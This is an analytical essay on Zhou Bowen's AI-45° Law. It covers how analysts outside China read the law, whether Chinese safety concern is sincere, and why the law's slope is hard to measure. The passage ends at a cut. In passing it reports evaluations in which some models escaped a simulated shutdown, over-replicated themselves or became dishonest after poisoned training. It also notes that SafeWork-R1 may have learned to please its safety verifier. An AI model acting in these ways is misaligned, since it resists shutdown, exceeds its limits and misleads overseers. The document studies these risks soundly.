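# How analysts outside China have read and criticised Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law

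## What does the AI-45° Law say?

The AI-45° Law is the principle that AI systems should grow safer at the same rate as they grow more capable. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed it in July 2024 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. The name comes from a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, where equal progress on both produces a 45° line. Some English texts call it the "45-degree law".

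Zhou came to the laboratory from industry. Tsinghua University's staff page, *Bowen Zhou*, says he worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017, where he rose from research scientist to director and served as chief scientist of the Watson Group. He then spent four years as head of the cloud and AI business at the online retailer JD.com, and in December 2021 he founded a company, Frontis.ai. The staff page dates his directorship of the laboratory from April 2024, while MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, dates it from July in its *Profile* of the laboratory. Either way, he was new to the post when he announced the law.

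Zhou's state-backed laboratory builds AI models and studies their safety, so his law applies to its work as much as to anyone else's. It publishes benchmarks that test, for example, how well a model resists attack or whether it would help someone misuse it for weapons.

### The speeches of July 2024

*让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (郜, 叶 and colleagues, 2024) reported Zhou's plenary speech in the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* on 4 July, the day he gave it. In this account, he began with the public's worries about AI: data leaks, privacy and copyright, then forgery and disinformation, bias, job disruption, and finally the loss of human control familiar from science fiction films. He said these dangers had begun to show but remained mostly potential. He also cited the May 2023 open letter in which hundreds of AI scientists and public figures asked for AI risk to rank as a global priority alongside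 pandemics and nuclear war. The state news agency's English report, Xinhua Silk Road's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024), quotes Zhou on data leaks, disinformation, bias and jobs, but omits loss of control and the AI-45° Law.

Zhou traced the worries to a single cause, an imbalance in AI development. His graph showed capability growing exponentially along the horizontal axis. He put AI safety methods on the vertical axis, such as red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), safety labels, guardrails and evaluations. He described these as fragmented and applied only after the fact. He called the result lame (跛脚), as in walking with a limp. He attributed the imbalance to a difference in investment, saying that safety research was less systematic than capability research and had fewer skilled people, a weaker commercial motive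 and less computing power. The conference organisers' press release, Barchart's *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024*, gives much the same diagnosis in English.

As a remedy, Zhou proposed a "system of technical thinking" (技术思想体系) that would put safety first while still letting performance grow over the long run. He called it the AI-45° balance law, though the usual English name omits "balance" (平衡). Under the law, development should roughly follow the 45° line over the long term, with room for short-term swings. He attached four requirements, all very general: strong technology, optimisation across the whole development process, participation by many parties, and agile governance.

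The next day Zhou took the idea to a more specialised audience when he gave the closing remarks at a forum on frontier AI safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, held the forum during the conference. Its English newsletter and reports are a main source on Chinese AI safety for readers abroad, but it has also co-written work with Zhou's laboratory, so it is not a fully independent interpreter of the law. By its account, Zhou warned that risks increase as the technology approaches "SuperAI", and named systemic risks to society, malicious use and loss of control. He asked for capabilities and safety measures to advance together and for a better balance of investment between them.

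Concordia AI reports that Wang Yingchun, deputy director of the laboratory's governance research centre, had described capabilities and safety measures advancing together at "approximately a 1:1 ratio" in a roundtable at the same forum. The ratio concerns how far each advances and leaves open how much money or labour that would take. Other speakers at the forum did propose budgets. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, suggested that 10% of AI research and development effort should go to safety, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong University professor Ji Weidong supported a third.

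The phrase "the same rate" is also ambiguous, because safety and capability can advance at the same rate without being on the 45° line. Suppose that both could be measured on one scale. They advance at the same rate if every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety, but being on the line requires the two to be equal. A developer who starts at 6 for capability and 2 for safety and adds three points to each will finish at 9 and 5, still four points apart. Zhou complained that AI already lies well below the line and said that it must not stay there for long. Taken literally, this means that a 1:1 ratio from now on would not be enough, and safety would have to improve faster than capability for some period.

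### The December 2024 paper

In December, Zhou and three colleagues at the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI, Chao Yang, Chaochao Lu and Yingchun Wang, set the idea out at length in a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They note that other researchers had made many proposals for assuring safety and issued many warnings of extreme risk, but that comprehensive guidance on balancing safety against capability was still missing. They offer the law as a "guiding principle" on the way to trustworthy AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). This fits MERICS's description of Zhou as both a proponent of AGI and an advocate of strong guardrails.

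The paper uses the term "crippled AI" for AI whose capability has outrun its safety, repeating the image of a limp from the July speech. It also uses the same two axes as the speech, and the 45° line is again the path on which capability and safety advance at the same rate. The paper also has two kinds of threshold, called red lines and yellow lines.

The red lines lie to the lower right of the 45° line, where capability is high and safety is low. Beyond them, a system's abilities or behaviour could lead to catastrophic or irreversible outcomes. Yang and colleagues took them from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, whose participants agreed on a list in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless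 people expressly agree and take part. It also says that no system should act to unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The other red lines cover cyberattacks and systems that deceive their creators, according to a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

This list does not quite fit the graph. The scientists in Beijing wrote flat prohibitions, so a model that gives real help with a nerve agent has crossed the line, however well its developers have done on other kinds of safety. On the graph, the red line is in the lower right, and whether a system crosses it depends on how much capability it has for its level of safety. The two can be reconciled if "safety" includes the safeguards that stop a model from doing the forbidden thing. A very capable model with strong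 safeguards would then sit higher up, clear of the red line. That reading is plausible, though it makes a great deal depend on whether the safeguards work.

Yellow lines are warning thresholds that come before the red lines. A system that reaches one should face stricter testing and stronger safeguards. Suppose a developer's tests find that a new model can write working attack code for publicly known software flaws but cannot yet carry out a whole attack alone. The model has not reached the red line on cyberattacks, but it may well have reached a yellow line. If so, its developer should tighten the tests and safeguards for this model now.

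Yang and colleagues state that strict adherence to the 45° line is "not mandatory". A system can fall well short of the safety the law recommends without breaking any rule of the scheme, because the firm limits begin only at the red lines. The yellow lines are the only markers between the 45° line and the red lines.

The paper's other main proposal is the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI, a three-layer approach to improving safety. Zhou had already outlined it at WAIC, and named it in homage to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose ladder of causation goes from seeing patterns to intervening to imagining what would have happened otherwise. The lowest layer, approximate alignment, covers current methods of training a model to fit human preferences. In the middle, intervenable layer, researchers change something inside a system and observe the effect to learn what causes its behaviour.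 In the top, reflectable layer, the system examines the consequences and possible risks of its own actions, using techniques such as value-based training and counterfactual reasoning. Zhou told the conference that the field was mostly on the lowest layer, with some attempts at the middle one, and that other technical routes to the 45° line might exist. In July 2025 the laboratory presented its own model, in *SafeWork-R1* (2025), to demonstrate the law.

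### A ceiling as well as a floor

Short English versions of the law tend to give only half of it. Concordia AI's report of the forum describes the aim as ensuring that safety does not fall behind in the race for innovation. TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026), an entry in the magazine's list of influential people in AI, quotes him as saying that capability and safety "should advance hand-in-hand". A reader of either could take the law for a simple call for more safety.

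Zhou's July speech also set an upper limit. According to 郜 and colleagues, he said that development cannot stay below 45° for long, and cannot stay above it for long either, because staying above it would obstruct development and industrial application. Both limits appear in the organisers' press release and in an English feature from the state news agency a year later, Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025). Shanghai AI Lab also gives both on the GitHub page of its AI45Lab, at least in the copy on an unofficial mirror site, where it adds that AI is below 45° "as at present" and should not go above it "to avoid constraining development".

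These versions differ slightly on the reason. According to the press release and the Xinhua feature, staying on either side of the line for long hinders development and industrial use. The GitHub text says this only of the upper side, where it fits more naturally. Above the line, safety is ahead of capability, as when a developer holds a model back until its safeguards are far stronger than it needs.

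Zhou says AI safety currently lags behind capability, so the ceiling constrains nobody at present. In principle, though, it rules out some policies. If a government required safety to stay permanently ahead of capability and allowed no new ability until its developer had proved it safe, that policy would satisfy the floor but, if it lasted, break the ceiling. This is awkward, because in the same speech Zhou spoke of putting safety first. He may have meant that safety should come first in the design process. The Xinhua feature suggests this reading, since it insists that safety belongs in a system from the start and "should not be an afterthought". A developer could then build safety in early and still keep its overall level in step with capability. In the speech as reported, however, Zhou did not explain how the two ideas fit together.

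### A recommendation under the name of a law

The AI-45° Law is a principle that Zhou and his co-authors recommend to people who build and govern AI, so the English word "law" can mislead. No legislature passed it, and the paper makes strict adherence optional. It also differs from the scaling laws of machine learning, which researchers derived from measurements and which describe how a model's error falls predictably as its developers add computing power, data and parameters. A scaling law has to match what happens, whereas Zhou introduced the AI-45° Law by showing that AI development does not follow it.

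Two years later, Zhou was still making this recommendation to an industry that, in his view, had not taken it up. In *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, reports on an article by Zhou in the official magazine of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Zhou complained that companies build their models first and add the guardrails later. Shanghai AI Lab has turned the same complaint into a slogan for AI45Lab, whose researchers want the industry to move from "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI".

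## Do analysts outside China read it as evidence of concern about frontier risk?

Few analysts outside China have commented on Zhou's law, but most who have take it as a sign that he worries about frontier risk. This is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, through people misusing them or losing control of them. The analysts differ over what kind of worry it is, and they can infer little about the Chinese state from their evidence about Zhou.

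### The published readings

Concordia AI most firmly reads the law as evidence of concern about frontier risk. Its review of the previous year, *AI Safety in China* (2025), gives Zhou's speech one clause, which says he was "endorsing simultaneously advancing AI capabilities and safety" and doesn't name the law. Zhou's placement in the review matters more than this wording, because Concordia AI reserved that part for experts who had expressed concern about frontier safety. He appears next to Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who had called for "provably safe AGI".

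The organisation went further in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), its report on the July 2025 WAIC, which uses the name "45-degree law" and treats SafeWork, a family of safety projects that Zhou had just announced, as the laboratory's attempt to put the law into practice. One of these projects, a framework for managing severe risks, sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. This list is good evidence for Concordia AI's reading, because a threshold for self-replication would not help with data leaks or biased hiring software. The laboratory also tested 18 leading models against the thresholds. However, Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, so it is partly praising its own work when it praises the follow-up.

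MERICS takes a more practical interest, judging the laboratory's usefulness as a partner more than Zhou's beliefs. Its profile of the laboratory describes Zhou's 2024 speech without mentioning the law or the 45° line. According to the profile, Zhou urged a shift of investment towards safety research, compared AGI to nuclear fusion and called safety a global public good. MERICS was writing after November 2024, when AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU first met as a network, without China. It argues that the laboratory has technical expertise that the European AI Office lacks, and that Europe would gain from working with it. MERICS credits Concordia AI for the claim that the laboratory leads on technical safety research, so the two organisations' readings are not fully independent.

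The closest study of Zhou's views from outside China is *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 essay by Karson Elmgren in Logogram, a newsletter on Chinese AI. Elmgren reports Zhou's claim to have been thinking about AGI since 2016, but finds that Zhou's public engagement with safety is more recent. Elmgren has doubts about the technical roadmap that accompanies the law, but accepts the law's underlying concern as real, mainly because Zhou's laboratory supports one of the largest and best groups of AI safety researchers in China.

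Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, sees a milder concern in it. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) call the "45-degree line" "the organizing idea in Chinese AI safety". In the recording, Labenz more cautiously calls it one "pretty broadly accepted guiding principle". He presents it as an example of the pragmatism typical of researchers who want to make each generation of systems work and are little influenced by science fiction. He also thinks it implies that very strong safeguards against abilities that do not yet exist would waste effort.

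Labenz's reading fits the ceiling in Zhou's speech, where he said that safety should not stay ahead of capability for long. Someone who fears that a single future system could escape control for good would want safety to be well ahead before that system arrives. With the 45° line, Zhou therefore expresses a worry about safeguards falling behind. His fear of catastrophe appears in his remarks on loss of control and in the red lines of the December 2024 paper. An analyst who looks only at the 45° line could reasonably conclude that Zhou is a moderate engineer, while one who starts from the red lines will find him much more alarmed.

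### An idea better known than its name

MERICS and Concordia AI's review of 2024 both describe the idea without naming it, and Labenz changes "law" to "line". One reason may be that the speech is hard to quote in English. Labenz's show notes link to a Chinese text, with a comment that no official English version was found. The December paper gave the idea an English name, but it was a technical paper that few policy analysts would have had reason to read.

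Several writers on Chinese AI safety leave Zhou out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, collected evidence that China wants to coordinate with other countries. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping, Premier Li Qiang and other officials, along with scientists and policy scholars such as Yao, but not Zhou. The omission does not mean that MIRI doubts him, because the AI-45° Law is advice to developers and does not depend on coordination between governments.

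*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) studies the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and profiles four people who helped to build it. Zhou is not one of them, although his laboratory is a member. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column by a writer who covers Asian technology, appeared in December, two and a half years after Zhou's speech. It describes China's turn towards safety and surveys recent work by Chinese companies and a laboratory in Shanghai, but does not mention Zhou or his law.

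### Earlier Chinese warnings

Several prominent Chinese statements of concern about frontier risk came before Zhou's speech, and some were much starker.

Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that could surpass people and improve itself. Logogram recounts that he was hopeful about it but admitted it might turn out to be a devil rather than an angel. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper that traced the security risks of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and what they called "uncontrollability of consciousness". Elmgren finds the paper muddled but counts it among the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI.

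Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, gave a different kind of warning at a 2022 conference in Wuzhen. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks were already hard to control. His main immediate worry was deepfake fraud, and at the time he dismissed the idea that people might use AI to make weapons. So although he raised the problem of control early, his warning is a weak precedent for concern about catastrophe.

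Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a much stronger example of concern about frontier risk. Like Huang, he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. He also signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk that Zhou cited in his speech a year later. According to MIRI, he told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term.

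By the first half of 2024, such talk had reached Chinese companies. Concordia AI reports that in June the chief executive of Baichuan, a start-up that builds language models, compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to wipe out humanity. Yao's remarks at the same conference as Zhou were more alarming than Zhou's. Singer and colleagues quote Yao describing AI as a new species far more powerful than people and warning that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A month later the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington, described a significant shift in how China's AI community had viewed and discussed safety over the previous two years, and Zhou's speech came late in that period.

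Most of the earlier speakers had said that advanced AI might be dangerous, or had listed things it must never do. Zhou, who headed a major state-backed laboratory that builds models, added a standing principle that safety and capability should progress equally in AI development, including at his own laboratory.

Huang, whose academy is the Beijing counterpart of Zhou's laboratory, has made a similar call for "investing as much in responding to risks" as in development, though Logogram gives no date for the remark. Zhou's law differs in asking for equal results rather than equal effort. Elmgren points out that shortly before Zhou's speech, METR, an American group that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a graph similar to his, with dangerous capabilities on the horizontal axis and protective measures on the vertical. Elmgren suggests, without claiming proof, that it influenced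 Zhou. If it did, Zhou broadened a graph about severe risks to cover AI capability in general.

### Is the concern sincere?

Some Americans doubt that China has any real debate about these risks. Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China. He was not talking about Zhou, but if he is right, statements like Zhou's are isolated or for show.

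Logogram concedes part of this. Elmgren thinks it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about safety largely to gain standing among the world's far-sighted technologists, and more likely when their interest in safety is recent and shallow. But Elmgren thinks such statements are quite unlikely to be mainly propaganda for foreigners. Most of the essay's sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. They would have been a very poor way to deceive foreigners, and their main effect has been on Chinese opinion.

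The argument is convincing for Huang's 2015 article. It is weaker for the AI-45° Law, because a speaker who wanted to impress foreigners would have acted in much the same way as Zhou. He announced the law at a conference that tries to attract foreign guests, repeated it the next day at a forum to which Concordia AI had also invited the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and then co-wrote a paper about it in English.

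Two other facts support Elmgren's side. The Shanghai newspaper's report of the speech included both loss of control and the law, while the state news agency's English report included neither. A campaign aimed at foreigners would have put them in the English report and left them out of the Shanghai one, although the conference organisers did include the law in their English press release. Zhou also published the 2026 complaint about late guardrails, which Trivium China reported, in the internet regulator's magazine. A complaint to Chinese officials about their own industry seems unlikely to have been meant to reassure Americans.

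None of this rules out domestic motives. Elmgren notes that Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security and so has a reason to stress the danger. The essay does not make this point about Zhou, but he has a similar incentive, because his laboratory studies safety and would benefit if the state spent more on it.

Zhou's principle also fits official policy. *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (范 and 江, 2026), published by the Shanghai news site The Paper, reports a July 2026 interview in which he praised China's leaders for their rare consistency in "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展与安全), a stock official phrase, and contrasted them with America's feuding parties and Europe's divided governments. He also offered a new image, comparing development and safety to a mountain climb rather than a tug-of-war, since each step up needs firm footing and nobody should stand still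 for the sake of safety. A sceptic could say that the mountain and the 45° line both illustrate the official phrase. Logogram warns that prudent Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and that some repeat what officials tell them to say.

In the same interview, however, Zhou compared AI to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people once grown. The official phrase did not require him to say that. Still, he could have said it out of caution rather than conviction, so his laboratory's work is better evidence. Huang has the longer record of warnings, but Elmgren finds that BAAI has produced little safety research. Zhou came to the subject later, but his laboratory has produced a good deal of it. By Elmgren's own test, Zhou's concern is recent but backed by research, so mere posing is a poor explanation of it.

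### From one scientist to the Chinese state

Even if Zhou means everything he says, it does not follow that China's leaders agree with him, although he runs a state-backed laboratory and a planning official has praised his law.

Specialists find even the leaders' own statements hard to interpret. In July 2026, Stanford's DigiChina project published a *Forum* on a speech that Xi had just given at WAIC. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS identified the speech as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but she thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people intend. She pointed out that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a real change of posture. She linked it to China's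 models approaching the frontier and to the country's wish for credible global leadership, and left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

Zhou's speech can hardly remove the doubt that Xi's own speech leaves, since Zhou is a laboratory director and spoke two years earlier. Zhou listed worries ranging from data leaks to loss of control, so an official could endorse the law with only risks such as data leaks in mind. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues more broadly that Chinese and foreign ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

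State support for safety institutions is ambiguous in the same way. Singer and colleagues believe that the experts behind CnAISDA are concerned about catastrophe, but that the government probably backs the association mainly to take part in global discussions. The government may support Zhou's laboratory for the same reason.

Beijing has since sent conflicting signals. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Thorbecke observes that officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, yet the safety framework Beijing issued in September 2026 mentions loss of control. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carried an essay warning that AI could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026)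 writes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

Xi said in his 2026 speech that, with AI advancing so fast, China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation that MIRI quotes. This is close to Zhou's idea, but Xi did not necessarily get it from him, since the idea is a natural one and Chinese diplomats had spoken of keeping AI under human control since at least 2023. Either way, Xi's sentence is better evidence of what the Chinese leadership fears than the AI-45° Law is.

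## Can progress along a 45° line be measured?

Judging whether an AI developer is on a 45° line requires an agreed way to score capability and safety, and Zhou and his co-authors did not propose one when they set out the law. Shanghai AI Laboratory has since published many test results under the law's name. Most show whether a model has passed a danger threshold, which is easier to measure than a slope.

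### An angle needs units

An angle on a graph depends on the scales of its axes. Stretching the safety axis to twice its height turns a 45° line into a 63° line, although nothing about the AI has changed. An angle on a map is meaningful because both directions are measured in kilometres. Capability and safety have no common unit, and Yang and colleagues state the law without choosing a unit for either.

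Suppose that a developer's new model raises its capability score from 40 to 60 out of 100 and its safety score from 70 to 77. The numbers are invented, but many AI tests produce scores like these. There are at least three reasonable ways to count the progress, and each gives a different angle:

| How to count progress | Capability | Safety | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 20 | 7 | 19° |
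| Percentage growth | 50% | 10% | 11° |
| Share of failures removed | 33% | 23% | 35° |

All three methods show safety falling behind here, but in other cases their results would conflict. If safety had risen from 90 to 95 instead, the angle would be 14° measured in points, which puts safety behind capability. Measured in failures removed, it would be 56°, which puts safety ahead, because safety failures would have fallen by half and capability failures by only a third.

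None of these methods is wrong. Counting points is the simplest, but measuring the share of failures removed may suit safety better, since cutting dangerous answers from ten in a hundred to five is a large improvement.

Yang and colleagues also allow some flexibility around the line "within a defined range", but do not give its width when they state the law. *R²AI* (2025), a later paper that builds on the law, repeats Zhou's point that only temporary departures from the line are acceptable, but its restatement gives no time limit.

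A defender could answer that the line only illustrates a goal, and that nobody needs exact units to see that safety is far behind. That is fair while the gap between safety and capability is as large as Zhou believes, but it becomes less convincing as the gap narrows, which is when a developer would most need to know which one to work on. It might be enough for AI researchers to agree on a basket of tests, as statisticians do with the basket of goods they use to measure inflation, even though a different basket would give a different figure.

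### Equal progress can preserve a gap

Even with agreed units, a developer who starts behind on safety cannot catch up on a 45° path. If capability is at 60 and gains 10 points a year, while safety is at 30, safety would have to gain 20 points a year to close the gap in three years, which is a path of about 63°. Equal gains might even leave the developer worse off, because a 30-point shortfall probably matters more in a model that can help design a pathogen than in one that can barely write an essay.

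Zhou seems to want to close the gap between capability and safety, which also makes the measurement harder because researchers would have to compare levels as well as rates. A common unit is enough to compare rates, but comparing levels also requires a common zero, so that equal scores mean equal levels. It is hard to say in what sense a score of 60 for capability would equal a score of 60 for safety.

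### METR's thresholds

The METR graph that may have influenced Zhou avoids most of these problems. Logogram's description of it fits an illustration in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which METR published under its earlier name, ARC Evals, ten months before Zhou's speech. In a responsible scaling policy, a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop. The graph shows protective measures staying ahead of dangerous capabilities.

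METR needs no common unit because it deals with one danger at a time. For bioweapons, a developer would test whether its model could guide someone through making one. If it could, the developer would need security strong enough to prevent theft before it could safely build the model, and monitoring and restrictions on use before it could safely release it. At each step, the developer makes a yes-or-no judgment about whether the protections are good enough for that danger, rather than measuring an angle. That judgment can be hard, and METR warned that tests might miss dangers or raise false alarms.

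The two approaches can lead to very different advice. If a harmless model becomes much better at translating poetry, the 45° line requires an equal gain in safety, whereas METR's policy might require no change. If the model then makes a small advance that lets it copy itself to other computers, the line requires only a small gain in safety, but METR would want very strong security and possibly a pause. Yang and colleagues can also handle this case, but only with their yellow and red lines, which they offer as a complement to responsible scaling policies.

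A commenter on *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, a forum post of METR's text, raised two objections to the METR graph that also apply to Zhou's. The commenter thought real progress looked more like "a mirrored L", with capability moving first and protection following later and less far, and also objected that nobody can plot dangers they have not yet imagined.

### The technical roadmap

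Logogram's own criticisms of the law concern the Causal Ladder, the roadmap of safety methods that accompanies it, rather than units or levels. They are mainly about how Yang and colleagues sorted the methods. Yang and colleagues put machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen data from a model, on the lowest layer and training with human feedback on the middle one. Elmgren points out that the two are not very different, since both often involve further training to discourage unwanted behaviour.

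Elmgren similarly criticises Yang and colleagues for presenting counterfactual interpretability as a more advanced form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Counterfactual interpretability usually refers to methods for explaining more traditional machine-learning models, while researchers developed mechanistic interpretability specifically for large neural networks.

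The ladder also lists research goals as if they were working techniques. One is scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check). Elmgren finds it unclear how the listed methods would work on human-level systems, and concludes that the framework "essentially just gestures at some areas of research that could help".

These faults affect measurement because the closest thing the paper has to a safety scale is based on the ladder. The scale has five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. Yang and colleagues put models such as Llama and Qwen on Level 1. They put an early version of OpenAI's o1 on Level 2 because its reasoning included some policy review and safety checks.

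The levels are ordered, but nobody can say whether the step from Level 1 to Level 2 is as large as the step from Level 2 to Level 3, so the scale cannot be used to calculate a slope. Yang and colleagues also placed these models according to the techniques used to develop them, but a model with advanced safety techniques could still behave badly in tests.

### What the laboratory has tested

The laboratory gave a more practical answer in July 2025 with the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI. It uses a system of thresholds, as METR does. For each danger, users of the framework consider where a model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. From this they define a red line, which is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line, which is a realistic scenario that could lead to it. Models in the green zone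 are fit for routine use with monitoring, and those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Under the framework, developers should suspend the development or use of models in the red zone.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's tests of 18 models, none of which reached a red zone. In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated five of the seven risk areas in a new version with the same title and added newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

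| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 | Finding in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Green | Limited success on harder tests |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow | Newer reasoning models more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some yellow | 1–5% of bad training data enough to cause wider dishonesty |
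| Uncontrolled AI research | Green | Agents became less safe as they built up memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some yellow | Few models escaped a simulated shutdown |
| Collusion | Not rated | No update |

The zones don't measure a slope. For self-replication, the laboratory proposed a warning threshold at a safety score of 0.4, which would be a horizontal line on Zhou's graph. A model that scores below 0.4 gets a warning, however capable it is.

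Even the colours are not always clear. The 2025 report's summary describes the models in the yellow zone for self-replication as reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. But the chapter on self-replication names Qwen-2.5-72b, which is not a reasoning model, and finds that reasoning tended to make models more restrained.

The researchers also plotted capability against safety for each model, which seems much closer to testing the law, but their capability score depends on which other models they tested. For each benchmark they calculated (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score), then averaged the results. On a mathematics test where scores ran from 6.7 to 86.7, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 became 0.67. If they had added a model that scored 100, the same 60 would have become 0.57. This method works for comparing models at one moment, but it is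 a poor way to track progress over several years.

A more serious problem is that the safety score for hacking challenges measures only a lack of hacking skill. The researchers defined safety as one minus the share of challenges a model solved. A small Llama model solved none and so received a perfect 1, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 25% and received 0.75. A model that becomes better at hacking must therefore move down the graph, and a developer could move it up a 45° line only by making it fail or refuse the challenges.

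*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion gradually declined across newly released models, and suggests that capability might be outpacing safety. That may be right, but for cyberattacks the scoring method would produce much of the decline by itself.

The self-replication tests are better evidence about the law, because a capable model could do well on them. The researchers put each model in charge of an overloaded computer service and counted how often it made too many copies of itself. Qwen-2.5-72b did so in every run, while Claude Sonnet 4, which was at least as capable, completed the task without ever doing so. This suggests that good safeguards can make a capable model safer than a weaker one, as Zhou's law requires.

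The hacking results also cast doubt on a straight line. Models with capability scores below 0.4 posed almost no risk, and risk rose clearly only above 0.8. If this pattern is typical, the need for safeguards stays low until models become strong and then rises sharply, which fits a threshold better than a constant slope.

The 2026 update does not provide a second point for drawing a line either. Liu and colleagues added 17 harder hacking scenarios, so the new results are not directly comparable with the old ones. Their new self-replication test used the 2025 models. They conclude that current risks are "manageable", but they do not sort the newer models into zones.

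### SafeWork-R1

The laboratory has tried most directly to demonstrate the slope with its model SafeWork-R1. The paper *SafeWork-R1* plots the model's capability and safety at successive stages of training and describes the result as "achieving the AI-45° Law".

The researchers began with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images. They trained it on examples of step-by-step reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Automated judges, which they call verifiers, scored its answers for safety, values and knowledge. In later stages, the researchers rewarded more efficient reasoning and taught the model to check outside sources.

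Its average on five general tests rose from 61.2 to 68.9, and its average on four safety tests rose from 63.4 to 89.2. These are good results, but measured in points, the angle is about 73° rather than 45°. The other two ways of counting give almost the same angle because both averages started at nearly the same level.

Alibaba's model, the starting point, scored 61.2 for capability and 63.4 for safety, so it was already almost exactly on the 45° line. SafeWork-R1 finished 20 points above the line, on the side where Zhou says AI should not stay for long. If these scores are treated as positions on Zhou's graph, they imply that Alibaba had the balance right and SafeWork-R1 upset it. Nobody at the laboratory would conclude that, so the scores cannot be the units that the law needs.

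The angle also depends heavily on the choice of tests. One of the four safety tests measures whether a model will answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. SafeWork-R1 gained 8 points on it, and the angle would be 46° if this were the only safety test. The general average leaves out a test of following instructions, on which the model's score fell from 86.3 to 74.9. If the average included it, the angle would be 80°. The researchers say the drop was not significant, but it is larger than the average gain on the other general tests.

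The researchers also tested SafeWork-R1 against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In long conversations, 90% of its responses were rated harmless, compared with 61% for Alibaba's model. However, the ratings came from the same safety verifier that had guided the training, and when the researchers read some of the conversations themselves, they found that it had underrated how harmful some of the content was. SafeWork-R1 may partly have learned to produce responses that this verifier rates well.

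Logogram questions whether the method is new. Researchers who try to make AI safe by design usually look for different architectures or mathematical guarantees, but Elmgren finds that SafeWork-R1 "does not obviously differ fundamentally" from the standard training of leading models. Ordinary methods could also improve safety and capability together, so this does not undermine the scores, but it weakens the claim that SafeWork-R1 is an example of building safety in from the start. The laboratory took another company's finished model and made it safer afterwards, the order of work that Zhou criticises.

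### Is safety keeping pace?

Concordia AI monitors models from 15 leading developers, so it is a useful check on the laboratory's results. It is not fully independent, though, because it co-wrote the framework. In November 2026 it also published another framework with the Chinese developer Z.AI, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026).

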